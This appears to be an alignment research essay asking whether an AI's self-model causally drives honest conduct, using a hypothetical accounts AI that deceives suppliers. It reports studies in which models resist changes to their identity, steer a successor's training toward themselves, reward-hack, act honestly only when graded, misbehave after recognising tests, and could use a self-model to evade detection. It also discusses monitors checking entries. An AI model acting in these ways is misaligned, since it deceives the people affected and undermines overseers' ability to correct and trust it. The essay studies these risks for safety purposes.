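Suppose an AI model that handles a company's accounts deceives suppliers in 40 per cent of cases where it has an incentive to. After training, it deceives them in 10 per cent and has begun to describe itself as honest. Researchers then restore the old self-model in the trained model. If deception stays at 10 per cent, the self-model played no part in the improvement. If it returns to 40 per cent, the whole improvement depended on the self-model. Here it rises to 30 per cent, so two-thirds of the improvement depended on the self-model.

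Training reduced deception by 30 points, and restoring the old self-model reversed 20 of them. Those 20 points are the *indirect effect*, the part of the reduction that depends on the change in the self-model. The other 10 are the *direct effect*, which remains after the old self-model is restored and may come from something like better bookkeeping habits. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies the same method to gender bias in language models, with parts of the network, such as single neurons, as the intermediate step.

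| | Old self-model | New self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | ? |
| After training | 30% | 10% |

Researchers can fill the empty cell with another experiment, putting the new self-model into the untrained model. If deception falls to 20 per cent, the self-model lowers it by 20 points with or without the other changes from training. If deception falls only to 36 per cent, the self-model does little by itself and depends on something else that training supplied, perhaps the ability to see that "miscellaneous income" hides a debt. In that case, the 4-point drop and the direct effect of 10 points add up to 14, well short of the total effect of 30. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) discusses this problem and avoids it by measuring the indirect effect after the other changes are in place, as in the main example.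 It also measures effects in log odds, which would put the self-model's share of the improvement at 75 per cent instead of 67.

The estimate also needs a lot of data. With 100 test cases in each condition, the 20-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

Finding the self-model is harder. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes *interchange interventions*, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Here they would give the old and new models the same refund case and copy some of the old model's activations into the new one. Copying too much would also bring back the old model's habits and make the self-model's effect look larger than it is, while copying too little might leave another version of the new self-model in place.

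Even if something can be read from a network's activations, changing it there may not change behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), activations from an agent's last steps of reasoning predicted how firmly it had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of .77. But replacing parts of those activations with ones from a run that favoured a different action didn't reliably change what the agent did. The researchers tried only some layers and directions, so the representation may still affect the agent's actions.

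### What else the edit might do

Even if an edit changes conduct, it may not have done so by changing the model's view of itself. Text about dishonesty may make dishonest acts more likely no matter whom it describes. To test this, researchers should make the same edit to a description of someone else. If teaching the model "Alex keeps refunds that belong to suppliers" makes it keep as many refunds as teaching it "I keep refunds that belong to suppliers", the effect doesn't depend on the model's view of itself.

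La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, ran a version of this control on eight small open models. In one of their 120 situations, the model plays a character who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before choosing, the model reads about an unrelated past deed. When a different person had done the deed, it had less effect in four of the models, but it still shifted the choices of three.

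Another AI assistant may be too similar to the model to serve as the "someone else" in this comparison, because Tice and colleagues' models behaved better after reading about well-behaved AIs in general. A human clerk would make a cleaner comparison. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a related experiment, in which researchers tell a model that the assistant Qwen3 has false beliefs or bad tendencies, then check whether the model shows these more when its instructions call it Qwen3 than when they call it Claude.

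Researchers should also try changing a morally irrelevant fact about the model, such as where its developer trained it, because fine-tuning of any kind can make a model careless. If teaching the model that it was trained in Ohio also raises deception by 20 points, the moral content wasn't responsible. Hao and Ho's edits were at least specific. Models that identified with their whole model family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject changes to anything else about themselves.

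La Cava and Tagarelli made a similar check when they steered their models' activations. Adding a direction extracted from good deeds raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17 points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16. In 14 of 16 comparisons, this direction had more effect than one extracted from pleasant but morally neutral events.

An edit to a model's self-description may also work as an instruction. "You are honest", placed in a prompt, can mean little more than "be honest", and a model can obey that without any view of itself. *The Quine Test* (2026) describes a way to investigate this. A model writes a description of itself to serve as another AI's instructions, and researchers give that AI a series of either-or questions. In another version, an observer writes the description after seeing only the model's choices on 90 questions. If the observer's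 description reproduces the model's choices as well as the self-description does, the self-description is probably just a good set of instructions.

Researchers could train a model on a description of itself as honest and leave that description out of the prompt, which removes the most obvious instruction to be honest. They could then compare this model with a copy trained on the rule "return refunds". The rule should help only with refunds, but a model that represents itself as honest should also admit losing an invoice.

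Finally, a study has to measure conduct. Hao and Ho measured choices in written scenarios. *what happens when a model thinks it is agi* also tested actions, using a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 600 examples to claim that it is AGI, an AI with general human-level abilities. The researchers gave the model real tools and scored actions with outside effects separately from what it said. They report a broad shift in behaviour compared with a matched control, but based on only 20 conversations per model.

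### Conduct that holds up under pressure

A self-model can meet the definition of causal but have too small an effect on behavior to be useful to a manager. For example, it would be causal even if restoring the old self-model raised deception by only half a point. Research on people suggests when a moral self-image is most likely to stop influencing conduct, and those are the situations in which to test an AI.

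If a model is honest only when it expects a grader to read its entries, its expectations about graders explain its honesty, whatever it says about its character. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed its grader wanted and found large effects, but they didn't alter its self-description. A full test would vary both, which no published experiment appears to have done. If an honest self-model cut deception by 20 points when the model expected a grader and by 2 points when it didn't, the self-model would mainly improve conduct the model expected to be graded.

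Such an experiment would also have to allow for models that realise the scenario is artificial. Models that suspect a test don't always behave better. According to *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognises a scenario as artificial and behaves unethically anyway, perhaps because nobody real would suffer.

A self-model should also keep its effect when dishonesty is rewarded. In the negotiation experiment, managers with a strong moral identity did not stay honest under that condition. For an AI, the incentive can come from a prompt that offers a bonus for balanced accounts, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or from training that rewards dishonest entries, which changes the weights and perhaps the self-model too. Khursheed and colleagues tried the second kind, and it gradually removed the protection their constitution had provided.

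An AI's self-model should hold up under the incentives the system will meet at work, and developers should publish how large an incentive they tested. It would be unreasonable to require the self-model to survive any amount of training against it, since developers need to be able to retrain a model with bad values.

An AI that handles accounts may process a thousand refunds a day and carry a record of its honest entries from one to the next. If moral licensing applied, the AI would become less trustworthy as its record improved. La Cava and Tagarelli found little sign of this in the eight models they tested. Compared with a bad past deed, a good one raised the probability of the moral choice by between 0.1 percentage points (the smallest OLMo model) and 15.4 percentage points (Gemma 2 9B), and the effect was clear in five models. Further good deeds generally strengthened the effect.

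However, the models were choosing for a character, so the study doesn't show how an AI responds to its own past actions. A model that acts consistently with its record is also risky once that record includes bad conduct, as Vaid's cheating agents showed. Ideally, a model's record, good or bad, would have little effect on what it does next.

A model may also discover that it has booked a refund as income. In identity control theory, people can restore a flattering impression of themselves without behaving any better, and a model could likewise decide that honesty never applied to refunds. It should instead reverse the entry and handle the next refund correctly. It also shouldn't keep claiming a perfect record, since that would be dishonest too.

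An AI's self-model should separate a standard ("I should return every refund") from an estimate ("I return about 98 in 100"), much as psychologists separate how much people care about being moral from how moral they think they are. After a lapse, the estimate should fall and conduct should improve, but the standard should stay the same. No published test appears to measure the standard, the estimate and conduct together, and the nearest results are mixed. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat that the record attributed to them, while one of La Cava and Tagarelli's models, Ministral, made more moral choices after reading about a bad deed, which resembles making amends.

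### Training that could create the link

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish training a model's self-description to fit its conduct from training its conduct to fit its self-description. A simple reward for accurate self-prediction shows why the difference matters:

reward = −(q − f)²

A reward for accurate self-prediction could subtract (q − f)², where q is how often the model predicts that it will deceive and f is how often it does. A model that predicts 5 per cent and deceives in 40 per cent of cases would lose (0.05 − 0.40)², or about 0.12. It could remove this penalty by cutting its deception to 5 per cent or by raising its prediction to 40 per cent. It would also get a perfect score if it deceived every time and predicted that it would. This reward can make self-reports informative, but it favours honest conduct only if the developer also penalises deception.

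Even accurate self-prediction is hard to teach. Lindsey attributes models' success at predicting themselves to their access to their own learned concepts. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained for self-prediction, the gains on one kind didn't carry over to another. They suggest that the computation behind any single answer doesn't represent how often a model behaves a certain way across many situations, so the model can only memorise that rate.

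Narrower predictions may transfer better. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. The training also helped them predict the effect of hints planted in questions, although it had not included such hints.

Another approach is to train description and conduct on the same cases. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if they removed a hint. They took the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training and used a penalty to limit changes in that behaviour, but it still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, although its training examples described the old. Without the penalty,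 its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues then copied the model's activations from one question into its processing of another. Copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the penalty. The answer and the explanation therefore seem to depend on some of the same internal processes.

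The same mechanism produces a model's explanation and its behaviour, so the explanation changes when the behaviour does. The experiment does not show that changing the explanation would change the behaviour. To make conduct follow the self-description, a developer would have to hold the description fixed and train the conduct to match it. Pres and colleagues propose doing this with the good traits that models already claim to have. Huang and colleagues also suggest training models to act on their stated values, and checking whether this makes them less helpful or fair. Getting a model to endorse a belief is not enough, since Jose and Stastny's models approved of their own reward hacking as harmless and still became misaligned.

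A developer could also build the link between self-model and action into the system around the model. Before the accounts model posts an entry, a monitor would compare the draft with the model's standard and send back anything that didn't fit. The monitor must be able to change the entry but not the standard, or it may resolve a mismatch by changing the standard to fit the entry.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) shows that even an accurate self-model affects a system's actions only if the system uses it. Its networks learned to predict the effects of interventions on themselves. The same learned self-model led to better decisions when it selected the action than when the system ignored it and acted at random. The experiment had no moral content, though, and a monitor for the accounts would still have to recognise "miscellaneous income" as a lie.

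### When the self-model is wrong

Tying an AI's conduct to its self-model is dangerous if the self-model is bad. An AI that sees itself as loyal to its employer above all else might cheat suppliers more reliably than one with no settled character.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained faults into 108 open models and then applied seven methods that make a model's answers consistent, for example across different formats. The two most successful methods reduced reward hacking in about 80 per cent of runs. But all seven usually made sycophancy worse, reducing it in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs.

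Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that come and go but strengthens stable ones. Majority voting shows how this could happen. If a model flatters the user in 70 per cent of its drafts and learns from the majority in each set of three, flattery rises to 78 per cent, while a fault that appears in 30 per cent of drafts falls to 22 per cent. But choosing between drafts explains only part of their results, because much of the fall in unstable faults came simply from training the models on their own output.

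A model could pass a mistaken self-model on to its successor. Hao and Ho had models choose the training mix for a successor. In 67 to 88 per cent of responses, the model gave half of the mix to its own idea of what "I" means. The percentage varied with the idea the model held.

The best reply is that a self-model that affects conduct also makes mistakes easier to fix. One edit to it could improve conduct in many situations, whereas if the self-model has no effect on conduct, developers must find and retrain each bad habit. *Propositional Alignment* suggests that a very capable AI might, on reflection, follow its view of its own values over its urges, so developers could align it by getting that view right. But this helps only if the AI accepts the edit, and Hao and Ho's models became more likely to reject changes to whatever they identified with. A safe self-model would therefore have to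 include the possibility that it is mistaken. Developers should also try to change it before release, while they can still act on any resistance.

### Good conduct without a self-model

Ruth might return refunds out of habit, without thinking about who she is. An AI could do the same. Pres and colleagues accept that consistent behaviour doesn't strictly require a representation of the self. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, a simple memory of past results did nearly as well as the self-model. The memory's choices fell short of the best available by 0.286 on average, compared with 0.261 for the self-model, but it picked the best action more often.

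The objection is sound for familiar cases, and a developer who could test every situation an AI will meet would not need a self-model, but few developers can do that. A habit of returning refunds may not help an AI when a supplier emails to ask whether an overpayment has turned up, but a general view of itself as honest might. Hao and Ho's models did apply bare facts about what they were to decisions that were absent from their training. Anyone who wants to rely on an AI's self-description also needs it to be connected to the AI's conduct, even if other systems behave well without one.

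Pres and colleagues warn that strong training for consistency could push a model towards a stable self-model whether or not its developers want one. That self-model could help it work out when people are testing it, and so help a badly behaved model avoid detection.

### Changing the words instead

A model under pressure to match its words to its deeds can change its words instead of its deeds, since the words may be easier to change. It can also be vague, because "I try to be honest where appropriate" is consistent with almost any set of accounts. Pres and colleagues note that a model can avoid contradicting itself by becoming overly cautious, and that people who judge consistency from explanations are easily fooled by plausible ones.

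A model that stops calling itself honest and admits to misbooking one refund in ten usefully gives the manager a good reason to check its work. The change becomes harmful if the model lowers its standard of honesty along with its estimate of how honest it is. To prevent this, developers can fix the standard in advance, penalise deception separately and score the estimate only on definite predictions, such as how many of the next 200 refunds the model will return. Even then, deception might fall for reasons unrelated to the self-model. To find out, developers would have to restore the old self-model and count the deceptive entries again, using refunds that the model has no reason to think anyone will check.
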